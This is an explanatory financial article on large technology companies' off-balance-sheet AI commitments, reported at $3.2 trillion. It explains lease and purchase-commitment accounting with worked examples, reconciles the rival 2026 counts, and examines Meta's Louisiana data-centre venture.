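# Big Tech's $3.2 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI commitments

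## How a signed contract reaches the balance sheet

A report published in November 2026 put the hidden AI-related debts of large technology companies at $3.2 trillion, nearly double the figure six months earlier. It attributed this to the companies' spending on AI infrastructure far outpacing their revenue from AI.

Most of the $3.2 trillion consists of signed contracts for data centres that have not opened and equipment that suppliers have not delivered. US accounting rules keep such contracts off the balance sheet at first and bring them on later, in stages. The Federal Reserve published its own count in the same month and put similar commitments at seven companies above $3 trillion. It warned that the figures are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*).

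### The basic terms

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and what it owes on a single date. What it owns are its assets, what it owes are its liabilities, and the difference belongs to the shareholders as equity. Take an invented company, Larkfield, which rents out computing power. At the end of the year its balance sheet looks like this, in millions of dollars:

| Assets | | Liabilities and equity | |
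|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 30 | Bank loan | 40 |
| Servers and buildings | 90 | Unpaid supplier bills | 12 |
| Right to use leased offices | 10 | Recorded leases | 10 |
| | | Taxes due | 3 |
| | | Total liabilities | 65 |
| | | Shareholders' equity | 65 |
| Total | 130 | Total | 130 |

Larkfield's borrowings are the $40 million it must repay to a bank. Its total liabilities are $65 million because they also include supplier bills, office leases and taxes. At a large company the gap can be very wide. Leung (2026), in *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, added up the filings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle and found that borrowings made up $430 billion of their $1.35 trillion in total liabilities.

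During the year, Larkfield took in $35 million more from customers than it paid out to run the business. Accountants call this cash from operations. Larkfield also spent $25 million on servers and buildings that it will use for years, which is its capital expenditure. The remaining $10 million is its free cash flow, which it can use to pay down the loan, reward shareholders or build up savings.

A company's accounts include notes, which are pages of text and tables that follow the balance sheet. An off-balance-sheet commitment is a binding promise to pay in future that appears in the notes but not yet among the liabilities. Companies had such commitments long before AI. *13.3 Accounting for Contingencies*, a US textbook chapter, cites the 2008 accounts of the chemicals maker DuPont. The balance sheet showed total liabilities of about $28.7 billion and, directly underneath, a heading for commitments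 and contingent liabilities with no figure beside it. The details, including purchase commitments, were in Note 19.

### A data-centre lease

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) is the private body that writes US accounting standards. Its lease standard, ASC 842, requires tenants to put all leases except short-term ones on the balance sheet. The date on which they do so matters here.

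Deloitte's *8.4 Recognition and Measurement*, which reproduces the standard with commentary, distinguishes a lease's inception from its commencement. Inception is the day the parties agree terms and the contract becomes enforceable. Commencement is the day the landlord makes the property available for the tenant to use. Between the two dates, the tenant records no asset or liability, and only has to disclose in a note any leases that have not begun but "create significant rights and obligations". If the landlord still has to build the data centre, the contract can remain an uncommenced lease for a long time.

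For accounting purposes, a lease commences when the tenant gets access to the property, regardless of the start date in the contract or when rent begins. In an example from Deloitte, a retailer's lease legally starts on 30 June, but the landlord lets it in on 1 March to fit out the shop, so the lease commences on 1 March. By the same rule, a cloud company that takes over a finished building and then spends months installing its own servers must record the lease when it takes over the building, possibly before it has paid any rent. A master agreement that covers several buildings can have a separate commencement date for each, so the leases for a large campus may reach the balance sheet at different times.

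When a data center starts operating, the tenant records a liability for the whole remaining lease but pays it off over the full term. At most the first rent falls due around then. Press accounts sometimes blur the difference between recording a liability and having to pay it. *AI tech companies have ‘hidden debt’ worth around $1.65 trillion, report claims* (Morales, 2026) described an earlier count by the newspaper Nikkei as obligations that "become due and payable once these data centers start operating".

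The company records the present value of its remaining payments, which is what they are worth today. A later payment has a lower present value because a smaller sum set aside now would grow with interest to cover it. At 5% a year, a company would need to set aside $952 million today to cover $1 billion due in one year, but $481 million to cover the same amount due in fifteen years.

Suppose a company signs a 15-year lease on a data centre at $1 billion a year, with each payment at the end of the year. The notes show the plain sum, $15 billion. To find the liability at commencement, divide each payment by (1 + r) once for every year of waiting, where r is the discount rate, and add up the results. For n equal payments of P the sum shortens to the annuity formula:

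PV = P × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] ÷ r

(To derive the shortcut, multiply the whole series by 1 + r and subtract the original series. Everything cancels except the first and last terms, which leaves r × PV = P − P × (1 + r)^−n.) With P at $1 billion, r at 0.05 and n at 15, (1.05)^−15 is 0.481, so the present value is $1 billion × (1 − 0.481) / 0.05, or $10.38 billion. The lease disclosed in the notes at $15 billion therefore enters the balance sheet at about $10.4 billion.

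The tenant will still pay the full $15 billion. The $4.6 billion left out of the initial liability is interest that builds up over the term. Each year the liability grows by 5% of its balance and shrinks by the $1 billion payment. In the first year interest adds $519 million, so the balance falls by $481 million after the payment. In the last year nearly the whole payment goes toward reducing the balance.

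| Point in the lease | Payments still to come ($bn) | Liability on the balance sheet ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | 15 | 0 |
| Commencement | 15 | 10.4 |
| After 1 year | 14 | 9.9 |
| After 5 years | 10 | 7.7 |
| After 10 years | 5 | 4.3 |
| After 15 years | 0 | 0 |

In practice, rent is often due monthly. Paying $83.3 million a month, with monthly interest at one-twelfth of 5%, raises the opening liability slightly, to about $10.5 billion, because the company pays sooner. Roughly $44 million of the first payment covers interest, and $39 million reduces the liability.

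The size of the opening liability depends on the discount rate, which the tenant determines when the lease commences, using information available then, rather than at signing. Under ASC 842, the tenant uses the rate built into the lease if it can readily determine it. Otherwise it uses its incremental borrowing rate, roughly what a lender would charge it for a secured loan of similar size and length. The example lease would add a liability of $11.1 billion at 4%, but $9.1 billion at 7%. The spread of the payments matters even more. A 30-year lease at $500 million a year also appears in the notes as $15 billion, yet at 5% its opening liability is only $7.7 billion. Converting a total from the notes into a balance-sheet figure therefore requires both the payment schedule and a discount rate, which has not yet been determined for a building still under construction.

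Some rent is never included in the lease liability. In one of Deloitte's examples, a tenant whose only rent is 2% of its gross sales records no lease liability, only a cost each year as the sales come in.

On the day it records the liability, the tenant also records a right-of-use asset, which represents its right to occupy the property. The asset equals the liability plus any prepaid rent and the direct costs of arranging the lease, minus any incentives from the landlord. In Deloitte's example, a five-year machinery lease with payments totalling $78,844 produces a liability of $65,328 at a 6.5% rate. Adding $750 of costs and subtracting a $2,500 incentive gives an asset of $63,578. Because the asset and liability are nearly equal, the start of the lease raises total assets and total liabilities by similar amounts and barely changes equity. Borrowings, in the narrow sense of bonds and loans,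 do not change.

The type of lease determines how it then affects profit. A finance lease is close to a purchase, for instance because ownership passes to the tenant at the end. The tenant reports interest and depreciation separately, and the combined cost is higher in the early years. Under an operating lease, the tenant reports one level cost each year. The liability falls in the same way under both, but the effect on free cash flow differs. Operating-lease rent reduces cash from operations, while the part of a finance-lease payment that reduces the liability counts as repayment of financing, so free cash flow, as defined above, doesn't include it.

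The rating agency Moody's counted $969 billion of undiscounted lease commitments at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Of that, $662 billion was for leases that had not begun and so were not yet on the balance sheet. If all of those leases ran for 15 years at 5%, like the example, they would add about $460 billion to the companies' balance sheets. The real leases vary in length and rate, so this is only a rough guide to how much discounting can reduce the total.

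### A chip order

A purchase takes a shorter path to the balance sheet than a lease, and the resulting liability usually lasts weeks rather than years. Suppose Larkfield orders $20 million of AI chips in March for delivery in September, with payment due 60 days after the invoice. The order doesn't change its balance sheet at the end of March, but the notes now mention a $20 million purchase commitment.

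The chips and the invoice arrive in September. Larkfield adds $20 million to its equipment and $20 million to its unpaid supplier bills. If nothing else changes, total liabilities rise from $65 million to $85 million and borrowings stay at $40 million. The commitment drops out of the notes because it is now an ordinary bill. Larkfield pays in November. Cash falls from $30 million to $10 million and total liabilities return to $65 million.

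The order counts as capital expenditure in the cash figures when Larkfield pays for it in November. In a year otherwise like the last one, capital expenditure rises from $25 million to $45 million, and free cash flow falls from $10 million to negative $10 million. If Larkfield paid the supplier with a new $20 million loan instead of using its cash, its borrowings would rise to $60 million. A purchase commitment therefore becomes debt in the narrowest sense only if the buyer borrows to meet it.

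If the supplier had asked for a $5 million deposit at signing, Larkfield would have recorded it immediately, moving that amount from cash to prepayments, another asset. The unrecorded commitment would then have been $15 million.

### Why signing is not enough

Both contracts bind the company from the day it signs, but neither counts as a liability until later. The reason is the word "present" in FASB's definition of a liability, "a present obligation of an entity to transfer an economic benefit", which the accounting firm Schneider Downs quoted when the board first proposed it. FASB's *Concepts Statement 8 Chapter 5 Recognition and Derecognition* also requires an item to meet the definition of an element of financial statements, such as an asset or a liability, before a company can record it.

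When Larkfield signs the contract for its chips, the supplier has yet to deliver them and Larkfield has yet to pay. Accountants call such an agreement an executory contract. US standards use the term without defining it, and Deloitte's *2.2 Scope* borrows a definition from the international rules, under which neither party has performed any of its obligations or both have partly performed to an equal extent. Larkfield has no present duty to pay until the supplier delivers. With a lease, the landlord performs by making the building available, and EY (2023) likewise places the tenant's financial obligation at commencement. A bond is different from the outset because the lender has already handed over its money and only the borrower still has to perform.

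One of Deloitte's examples shows how a company's liability depends on whether the vendor has done the work. A glass-container maker signs an 18-month contract for a $1.5 million inventory system and pays $250,000 a quarter. On 1 September of the first year, it sends the vendor a notice of breach because the system will not meet its needs, and the vendor stops work. The company pays for the services it received up to that day. It records no contractual liability for the unperformed work, but it must consider separately whether a dispute over the termination could cost it money. If the vendor had finished the work, the company would have had to record the full amount due, even if it thought the vendor was likely to offer a discount or be lenient about payment.

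If Larkfield recorded the contract at signing, it would have to record both the duty to pay $20 million and the right to receive chips that it presumably thinks are worth at least $20 million. Its assets and liabilities would both rise, and its equity would not change. The international rules lead to much the same result as the American ones. eCampusOntario's *12.6 Commitments and Guarantees*, a textbook chapter based on the international rules, explains that companies normally record neither an asset nor a liability when neither side has performed, but must disclose contracts to buy equipment.

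The contracts are still hard to walk away from. Under US rules, a firm purchase commitment must fix the significant terms, including price and timing, and carry a penalty large enough to make it probable that the parties will perform. One such penalty is take-or-pay, which requires the buyer to make a fixed payment each period whether or not it takes delivery.

The rules are less clear when a contract becomes unprofitable before delivery. If chip prices halve in July, Larkfield must still pay $20 million in September. Specific US rules cover losses on firm commitments to buy inventory, but Larkfield is buying equipment for its own use. Where no specific rule applies, Deloitte concludes from comments by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, that companies generally should not record the loss in advance. Larkfield may still have to disclose the contract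 so that its accounts do not mislead. When a lease becomes unprofitable before it commences, FASB refers companies to its separate standard on uncertain losses, but the lease standard does not specify when that standard should apply. Deloitte advises tenants in that position to consult their accountants.

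## What the $3.2 trillion counts

The publisher of the $3.2 trillion figure, its exact date and the companies it covers remain unconfirmed. It may come from a follow-up to Nikkei's July count, since it is 1.94 times the $1.65 trillion that Nikkei found, but that ratio is not enough to identify the publisher. What the total contains is easier to infer, because several analysts added up the same kinds of contract during 2026, and three of them reached totals between $3 trillion and $3.2 trillion.

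### The rival totals

In an early count in May, the investment bank Morgan Stanley found nearly $1.8 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments at six companies, according to *科技巨头为AI投入背负1.8万亿美元表外负债* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The total consisted of $982 billion in purchase commitments and $822 billion in leases that had not yet begun.

On 21 July Nikkei published its $1.65 trillion figure for five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*, a repost of the article, says that the data include some estimates and that the total could rise because four of the five were about to publish results. The press label spread quickly, and by the end of the month Ma (2026) was calling the same sum "hidden borrowing" in *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever*.

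Morgan Stanley's next count, on 25 August, was more than $3.1 trillion. It covered Nikkei's five companies and two chip companies, Nvidia and Broadcom, and added guarantees and other financial support to the leases and purchases. The five accounted for more than $2.7 trillion, according to 金融界's *大摩：AI相关表外承诺规模突破3万亿美元* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial site. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) gives the two largest parts as $1.1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun and $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments.

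In September, Moody's counted about $2.8 trillion for the five companies, including guarantees, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026). In late October, the financial blog ZeroHedge rebuilt Morgan Stanley's tally from company filings, including the rocket company SpaceX, and reached $4.1 trillion. The Federal Reserve's November count covers the same seven companies as Morgan Stanley's August count. It combines more than $1 trillion of leases that have not yet started with more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees, as Lichtenberg reported. Cape Fear Advisors, in *How to Read an AI Headline* (2026), rebuilt the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion.

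| Published in 2026 | Counted by | Companies | Categories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Morgan Stanley | The five and Nvidia | Leases, purchases | $1.8 trillion |
| July | Nikkei | The five | Leases, purchases | $1.65 trillion |
| August | Morgan Stanley | The five, Nvidia and Broadcom | Leases, purchases, guarantees and other support | Over $3.1 trillion |
| September | Moody's | The five | Leases, purchases, guarantees | About $2.8 trillion |
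| Late October | ZeroHedge | A wider group with Nvidia, Broadcom and SpaceX | Morgan Stanley's tally, rebuilt from filings | $4.1 trillion |
| November | Federal Reserve | The five, Nvidia and Broadcom | Leases, take-or-pay contracts, guarantees | Over $3 trillion |
| November | Cape Fear Advisors | The five, Nvidia and Broadcom | Leases, purchases, guarantees | $3.18 trillion |

*美国科技巨头AI“隐性债务”近3万亿美元* (陈, 2026) describes another August count that covered nine companies but came to slightly under $3 trillion, less than Morgan Stanley's total for seven. The two counts must differ in their categories or in the dates of the filings they used. Counts with similar scope are much closer. Moody's and Morgan Stanley are within about $100 billion of each other on the five companies, and the three totals for the seven companies are within about $200 billion.

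### Rebuilding Nikkei's $1.65 trillion

Leung reproduced Nikkei's total from the companies' SEC filings. In the notes to the five companies' accounts, leases that have not yet begun add up to $821.4 billion. Purchase commitments, including construction work, add up to $829.2 billion. The sum is $1,650.6 billion, which rounds to Nikkei's figure. Since public filings alone produce the published total, any estimates in Nikkei's data probably did not change it much.

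The $3.2 trillion excludes spending that the companies have planned but not signed contracts for. The signed contracts vary in how firmly they commit the buyer to spend. Some of the disclosures cover open purchase orders, and for some contracts that the buyer can cancel, the total includes only the minimum cancellation fee.

Not all of the $3.2 trillion is for AI. The half made up of purchase commitments covers energy, inventory and content as well as servers and construction, and the filings do not separate purchases made for AI from the rest. "AI-related" therefore describes what drives the total and may not apply to every contract.

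Morgan Stanley's May count and Nikkei's July count used essentially the same filings and nearly the same calculation. Nikkei's total was lower because it left out Nvidia, not because commitments had fallen since May. Nvidia accounted for $155 billion of the $982 billion in purchase commitments that Morgan Stanley counted. Without Nvidia, purchases fall to $827 billion, and adding the $822 billion of leases gives $1,649 billion.

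Because the two match so closely, their company figures can go side by side. 虎嗅网 gives Morgan Stanley's purchase figures for Alphabet and Meta. 金融界's *AI热潮推高谷歌、微软等美国五大科技巨头隐性债务，总规模达1.65万亿美元* (2026), a summary of Nikkei's article, gives totals for Meta and Oracle. Leung gives both parts for Microsoft. The rest belongs to Alphabet and Amazon.

| Company | Total in Nikkei's count ($bn) | Known parts ($bn) |
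|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 420 | Purchases 238, leaving about 180 of leases |
| Microsoft | 339 | Leases 197, purchases 142 |
| Oracle | 273 | |
| Alphabet and Amazon together | About 619 | Alphabet's purchases 332 |
| All five | 1,651 | Leases 821, purchases 829 |

陈 puts Alphabet at only about $250 billion. That cannot be a complete figure if its purchase commitments alone were $332 billion.

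Oracle has the smallest revenue of the five, but its commitments are very large for its size, and Nikkei found that they had grown more than thirtyfold in four years. Subtracting the other three companies' purchases from the $829 billion leaves about $117 billion for Oracle and Amazon together, so at least $156 billion of Oracle's total must be leases. Oracle rents data centres from outside operators for Stargate, its project with OpenAI. On Morgan Stanley's figures, counting signed leases as capital expenditure would raise Oracle's capital expenditure from 76% of its revenue to 189%, and Microsoft's from 33% to 44%.

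Nikkei's $1.65 trillion total combines figures from dates almost a year apart. Microsoft's lease figure is from March 2026, but its purchase commitments are from June 2025, the end of its previous financial year. Oracle's figure is from the end of May 2026. The total was therefore bound to jump when Microsoft next updated its purchase commitments.

Alphabet was the first of the five companies to update its figures. Leung found that its next quarterly filing raised their combined total by about $490 billion, or 30%, to $2.14 trillion, just after the previous total had been published.

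### What the mid-2026 filings added

Cape Fear Advisors, which publishes a newsletter on AI and markets, used the filing closest to 30 June from each of the seven companies. It found $1.14 trillion of leases that had not yet started, $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, and $115 billion of guarantees the companies had given on behalf of others. The Fed published thresholds and a chart but no company figures, so the firm's total cannot be checked exactly against the Fed's. Reading the chart by eye, the firm puts the Fed's total at about $3.07 trillion, within 4% of its own.

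The rebuild's total rounds to $3.2 trillion, so the claimed amount matches what the filings show for these seven companies at mid-2026. This match does not establish that the rebuild was the source of the November claim. Comparing the rebuild with Nikkei's count shows where the additional $1.5 trillion came from.

| Item | Nikkei's count ($bn) | Mid-2026 rebuild ($bn) | Change ($bn) | Main reason |
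|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's leases | 197 | 329 | +132 | New contracts |
| Other leases | 625 | 811 | +186 | New contracts, two more companies |
| Alphabet's purchases | 332 | 707 | +375 | New contracts |
| Nvidia's purchases | Not counted | 279 | +279 | Wider coverage |
| Other purchases | 497 | 944 | +447 | New contracts, Broadcom added, a year of Microsoft's orders |
| Guarantees | Not counted | 115 | +115 | New category |
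| Total | 1,651 | 3,185 | +1,534 | |

Alphabet's contracts account for the largest identifiable rise. The company had $707 billion of supply, energy and content contracts at mid-2026, more than double the $332 billion in Morgan Stanley's May count. 虎嗅网 describes the earlier figure as hardware orders, but the two are probably comparable, because Morgan Stanley's purchase total without Nvidia is within $3 billion of Leung's, which also covers energy and content. If they are, purchases account for about $375 billion of the $490 billion that Alphabet's filing added, and leases are the most likely source of the rest.

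Microsoft's uncommenced leases rose from $196.6 billion in March to $329.1 billion in mid-2026, an increase of two-thirds in three months. The company probably signed new leases worth more than the $132.5 billion difference, because any lease that began during the quarter dropped out of the closing figure.

Nvidia's commitments are orders it has placed for the supplies and manufacturing capacity it needs to make chips for its customers. They grew from $155 billion in the May count to $279 billion.

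The guarantees are different because the guarantor may never pay anything. Under a residual value guarantee, a tenant promises to make up part of the shortfall if a building is worth less than an agreed sum when the lease ends. With an agreed sum of $10 billion, the tenant owes up to $3 billion if the building is worth $7 billion, and nothing if it is worth $11 billion. The rebuild counts every guarantee at its cap, the most the company could have to pay, and adds that to the rent the company has firmly agreed to pay. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, accordingly described the Fed's own figure as a "potential maximum nominal value".

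Alphabet's guarantees were the largest, at $51.4 billion. Most of that sum, $43.8 billion, supports the credit of data-centre VIEs. A VIE, or variable interest entity, is a company that another business can control or support through contracts rather than by owning most of the shares. Broadcom had $29 billion of guarantees, Meta $28 billion, Nvidia $3.5 billion and Oracle $3.3 billion. Together, the five companies' guarantees come to about 4% of the total. Most of the $3.18 trillion is therefore for data centres that the seven companies will use themselves and goods that they have ordered.

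For Meta's Louisiana campus, the total includes both the rent on the buildings and a guarantee of their value when the lease ends. Meta could owe both, so this is not strictly double counting, and Meta also adds the two when it calculates its maximum exposure. But it has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers payment "not probable".

The total excludes the debts of the businesses that the guarantees support. Some of these businesses are special-purpose vehicles, separate companies that each own and finance one project. Meta, for instance, used one to keep $27 billion of data-centre debt out of its own accounts, according to 虎嗅网. Adding that debt to Meta's guarantee and rent would count much of the same building twice.

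The largest guarantee came too late for the mid-2026 filings. On 17 August Nvidia agreed to back up to $105 billion of obligations at PORTS-Pike, an Ohio data-centre campus that the developer SB Energy is building and OpenAI will rent. Nvidia must pay after "specified tenant insolvency or uncured monetary default events". The guarantee takes effect in stages as the leases begin, then declines over 20 years. Adding it would nearly double the guarantees to $220 billion and raise the rebuilt total to about $3.29 trillion.

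Morgan Stanley's August count may already include it. Subtracting the $1.1 trillion of leases and $1.7 trillion of purchases from $3.1 trillion leaves around $300 billion for guarantees and other support. That is well above the $115 billion in the mid-2026 filings, but all three numbers are rounded, so this is only suggestive.

### Counting the same chip twice

A total that includes Nvidia and Broadcom as well as their customers counts some chips twice. Suppose Microsoft orders $100 million of chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders $40 million of components and manufacturing to make them. If neither order has arrived by the end of the quarter, Microsoft discloses a commitment of $100 million and Nvidia discloses one of $40 million. Adding the two gives $140 million, but Microsoft will spend only $100 million, part of which will pay for Nvidia's $40 million order.

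Whether this is a mistake depends on what the total is used for. The $40 million is a duplicate if the total is meant to show how much the industry has agreed to spend on infrastructure. But a lender to Nvidia would count both promises, because Nvidia would still have to pay its own suppliers if Microsoft cancelled or failed to pay. The two promises expose two companies to loss, and the Fed is interested in how losses could spread between companies, which is a reason to include both.

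The overlap is at most about $400 billion, or 13% of Morgan Stanley's August total. Leaving out the suppliers, Nvidia and Broadcom, removes all of the overlap and lowers that total from about $3.1 trillion to $2.7 trillion. The true overlap is smaller because both suppliers also sell to customers outside the five companies, and the suppliers' share of the total includes guarantees, which are not chip orders.

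### Did the total nearly double in six months?

If the $3.2 trillion covers the seven companies at mid-2026 and is compared with Nikkei's $1.65 trillion, roughly 30% of the increase comes from counting more items. Nvidia and Broadcom add about $400 billion, and guarantees by Alphabet, Meta and Oracle add another $83 billion.

For the same five companies and only the two categories Nikkei used, the mid-2026 total is about $2.6 trillion on Morgan Stanley's figures and $2.7 trillion on Moody's, after subtracting the $83 billion of guarantees. That is an increase of about 60% to 65%, well short of the doubling in the headline. But most of the increase came in about three months, between the March and June filings. On this reading, the total grew faster in those months than the headline implies, since a total that doubles in six months grows by about 41% every three months.

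Part of that speed comes from Microsoft's accounts. When its filing for June 2026 replaced the June 2025 purchase figure, a year of new orders entered the total at once. The published company figures do not give the exact amount, but it is part of the $447 billion rise in "other purchases" in the table above, along with Broadcom's contracts and new orders by Amazon, Meta and Oracle.

Alternatively, the $3.2 trillion could cover only the five companies and use their filings for September. The six months would then run from March to September, and the two totals would be closely comparable. To reach $3.2 trillion from $2.7 trillion to $2.8 trillion at mid-2026, the five companies' total would have had to grow by 14% to 19% in one quarter. That would be slower growth than in the previous quarter, so "nearly doubled in six months" could then be accurate.

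The lease figures allow a separate check over an actual six months. Fortune reported $662 billion in leases for the five companies at the end of 2025. By mid-2026, the total for all seven companies was about $1.0 trillion on the Fed's chart and $1.14 trillion in the rebuild. That is an increase of 51% to 72%, even with two extra companies in the later figure. Any near-doubling over that period would have had to come from purchases, which Alphabet's filing makes plausible.

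Growth measured over longer periods depends less on the starting date. Using Nikkei's categories, Leung found $206.3 billion in the 2022 financial year, so the total had grown eightfold by July 2026. Moody's figures also show an eightfold rise, from $350 billion in 2023 to $2.8 trillion in 2026. Growing eightfold in three years means doubling every year on average, so nearly doubling in six months would be about twice that pace.

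## The case for treating the commitments as debt

People who call the commitments debt generally accept that the companies follow the accounting rules. They object that the rules keep commitments off the balance sheet until delivery, while lenders and shareholders want to know how much future cash a company has already promised.

Of those who treat the commitments as debt, Nikkei's reporters used the strongest label, "hidden debts". *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn* accepts that companies can legitimately disclose such contracts only in the notes, but warns that retail investors may miss the risk. *不透明融资增加，美五大科技巨头“隐性债务”达1.65万亿美元* (倪, 2026) reports that the Nikkei article also recalls Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts off its balance sheet, though it calls the technology companies fundamentally different. The Nikkei article cites economists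 at the Bank for International Settlements, who use the term "shadow borrowing" for raising money from institutions without adding to recorded debt.

Moody's calls the obligations debt-equivalent, Ma reported, and adds leases to its own measure of a company's debt once the leases begin. Morgan Stanley's accounting analysts are more cautious. They consider the obligations future cash outflows that the companies have already locked in, and see a problem of timing and disclosure, not an imminent threat to solvency, according to GMT8 Press' *The taste of an AI version of the subprime mortgage crisis*.

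### Renting compared with borrowing

Suppose two companies need identical data centres. Alder borrows $10.4 billion at 5% to build its own, and repays the loan in 15 yearly instalments of $1 billion after the data centre opens. Birch signs a 15-year lease at $1 billion a year, and its landlord borrows $10.4 billion to build the data centre. The comparison below ignores interest during construction.

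| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowings the day before opening | $10.4 billion | None |
| Lease liability the day before opening | None | None |
| Lease liability the day after opening | None | $10.4 billion |
| Yearly payment for fifteen years | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Owns the building at the end | Yes | No |

Until the building opens, Birch looks free of debt and Alder doesn't, although both have to make the same payments. Once it opens, their total liabilities match, but a measure of debt that counts only bonds and loans still excludes Birch's lease. Birch may even be in a weaker position, because a company can't sell a data centre it doesn't own or pledge it to support more borrowing. Moody's makes this point in its February report on the five companies, *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026).

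In both cases somebody borrowed $10.4 billion, and the lender expects to be repaid from Alder's or Birch's payments. According to Axios's account of Morgan Stanley's August analysis, real developers and suppliers also borrow against the promises of highly rated technology companies, which lets them build capacity before those companies pay or record anything.

Most of the leases will reach the balance sheet if the landlords deliver. David Gonzales, an analyst behind the February report, described the $662 billion of leases that had not begun as "yet to be on the balance sheet" rather than missing, according to Fortune's *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data-center buildout*. Such leases totaled $231 billion a year earlier.

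Moody's found that the $662 billion in signed leases equals 113% of the five companies' adjusted debt, which already includes leases in use. That puts adjusted debt at about $586 billion. As Moody's noted, the comparison is too harsh because the leases are undiscounted. At their rough present value of $460 billion, worked out earlier, they would still increase adjusted debt by 78%.

In *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its accounts for March 2026, Meta listed $237.7 billion of "non-cancelable" contracts, mostly for cloud capacity, servers, data centres and consumer hardware. It had also set aside $5 billion of money-market funds because of restrictions in one purchase agreement, and expected to regain free use of the money only after meeting its obligations under that agreement. This put Meta in much the same position as a borrower who pledges cash to a bank.

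Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* that the non-cancelable contracts had reached $454.5 billion by 30 September. Uncommenced leases had risen from $182.9 billion to $355.7 billion, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). Together, the contracts and leases grew by 93% in six months, to about ten times Meta's long-term debt of $80.9 billion. Long-term debt alone therefore leaves out most of what Meta has agreed to pay.

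### Counting leases as capital expenditure

Leasing also makes a company's investment look smaller. When Alder builds its data centre, the cost appears in capital expenditure. Birch leases the same building and reports no capital expenditure. Morgan Stanley therefore recalculated Microsoft's and Oracle's capital expenditure as a share of revenue to include finance leases, the kind closest to a purchase. GMT8 Press gives the results for two fiscal years.

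| Company and fiscal year | Capital expenditure as a share of revenue | With finance leases added |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2026 | 33% | 44% |
| Microsoft, 2027 | 50% | 64% |
| Oracle, 2026 | 76% | 101% |
| Oracle, 2027 | 115% | 189% |

The jump from 76% to 189% quoted earlier for Oracle comes from 虎嗅网, which compared the 2026 ratio without leases to the 2027 ratio with them. Including leases raises Oracle's ratio from 76% to 101% in fiscal 2026 and from 115% to 189% in fiscal 2027. Microsoft's rise from 33% to 44% compares figures for the same year. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so the 2027 figures were forecasts when Morgan Stanley published them in mid-2026.

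虎嗅网 also says the addition includes all leases that have not begun, which can't be right. It puts Oracle's uncommenced leases at $261 billion. For that sum to equal the 25 percentage points added for 2026, Oracle would need yearly revenue of over $1 trillion, many times its actual revenue. Morgan Stanley more likely added only the finance leases it expected to begin in each year. Oracle's much larger addition for 2027, 74 points, would then reflect data centres due to open that year.

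The adjusted ratios help an investor compare companies that buy with companies that rent. They don't measure the cash a company spends in a year. At 189%, Oracle would take on $1.89 of new buildings and equipment for each dollar of revenue, but it would pay for the leased part over many years.

Oracle's total fits the debt argument best. Nikkei put its commitments at $273 billion, and based on 虎嗅网's lease figure, roughly 95% of them were leases. At Microsoft the share was 58%.

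Morgan Stanley pointed out that, besides using bonds and leases, the large cloud companies were in effect borrowing from their suppliers by taking longer to pay them. The companies owed about $110 billion in unpaid bills for capital expenditure. Oracle's average payment time had risen by 370% in a year, Meta's by 73% and Microsoft's by 69%. These bills are already included in total liabilities, although GMT8 Press lists them as off-balance-sheet. Morgan Stanley's May count of $1.8 trillion excludes them.

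### Meta's Louisiana data centre

The deal critics cite most often is Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta (2025) announced in October that it would develop the campus through a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. The Blue Owl funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The buildings and their power, cooling and network connections will cost about $27 billion. The two sides agreed to fund this in proportion to their stakes, with about $21.6 billion coming from Blue Owl's funds and $5.4 billion from Meta.

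Meta contributed land and the construction work it had already done. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. Meta manages the construction and will manage the property. Meta therefore received cash at the start for a campus it was already building and still plans to use.

Most of the outside money is debt. A special-purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor raised $27.3 billion, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026), and the bond manager PIMCO was among the buyers. That is more than Blue Owl's $21.6 billion share of the building costs. Some of the difference probably covers interest during construction, since the campus earns no rent until 2029.

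Beignet issued the $27.3 billion of bonds, so the debt isn't included in Meta's borrowings and the bondholders have no direct claim on Meta for repayment. Repayment depends on the rent, the value of the campus and any other promises Meta has made to the venture.

Under US rules, a company must bring such a venture into its own accounts if it is the "primary beneficiary", which roughly means that it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the venture's results and a significant share of the venture's gains or losses. Meta concluded that it was not the primary beneficiary, according to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026). Its auditor, EY, accepted the conclusion but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for judgments that an auditor found especially difficult.

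Meta will rent the whole campus under leases that begin in 2029, each with a first term of four years and options to renew for up to 20 years in total. Rent for the first terms comes to $12.3 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. A lender would hesitate to finance a $27 billion campus for a tenant that could leave after paying less than half that amount in rent, so Meta also gave the venture a residual value guarantee.

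The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends a lease or doesn't renew it, and certain other conditions are met, it must pay the difference if the property is worth less than an agreed threshold. The thresholds for all the properties initially total about $28 billion, roughly the size of the vehicle's debt, and decline over time.

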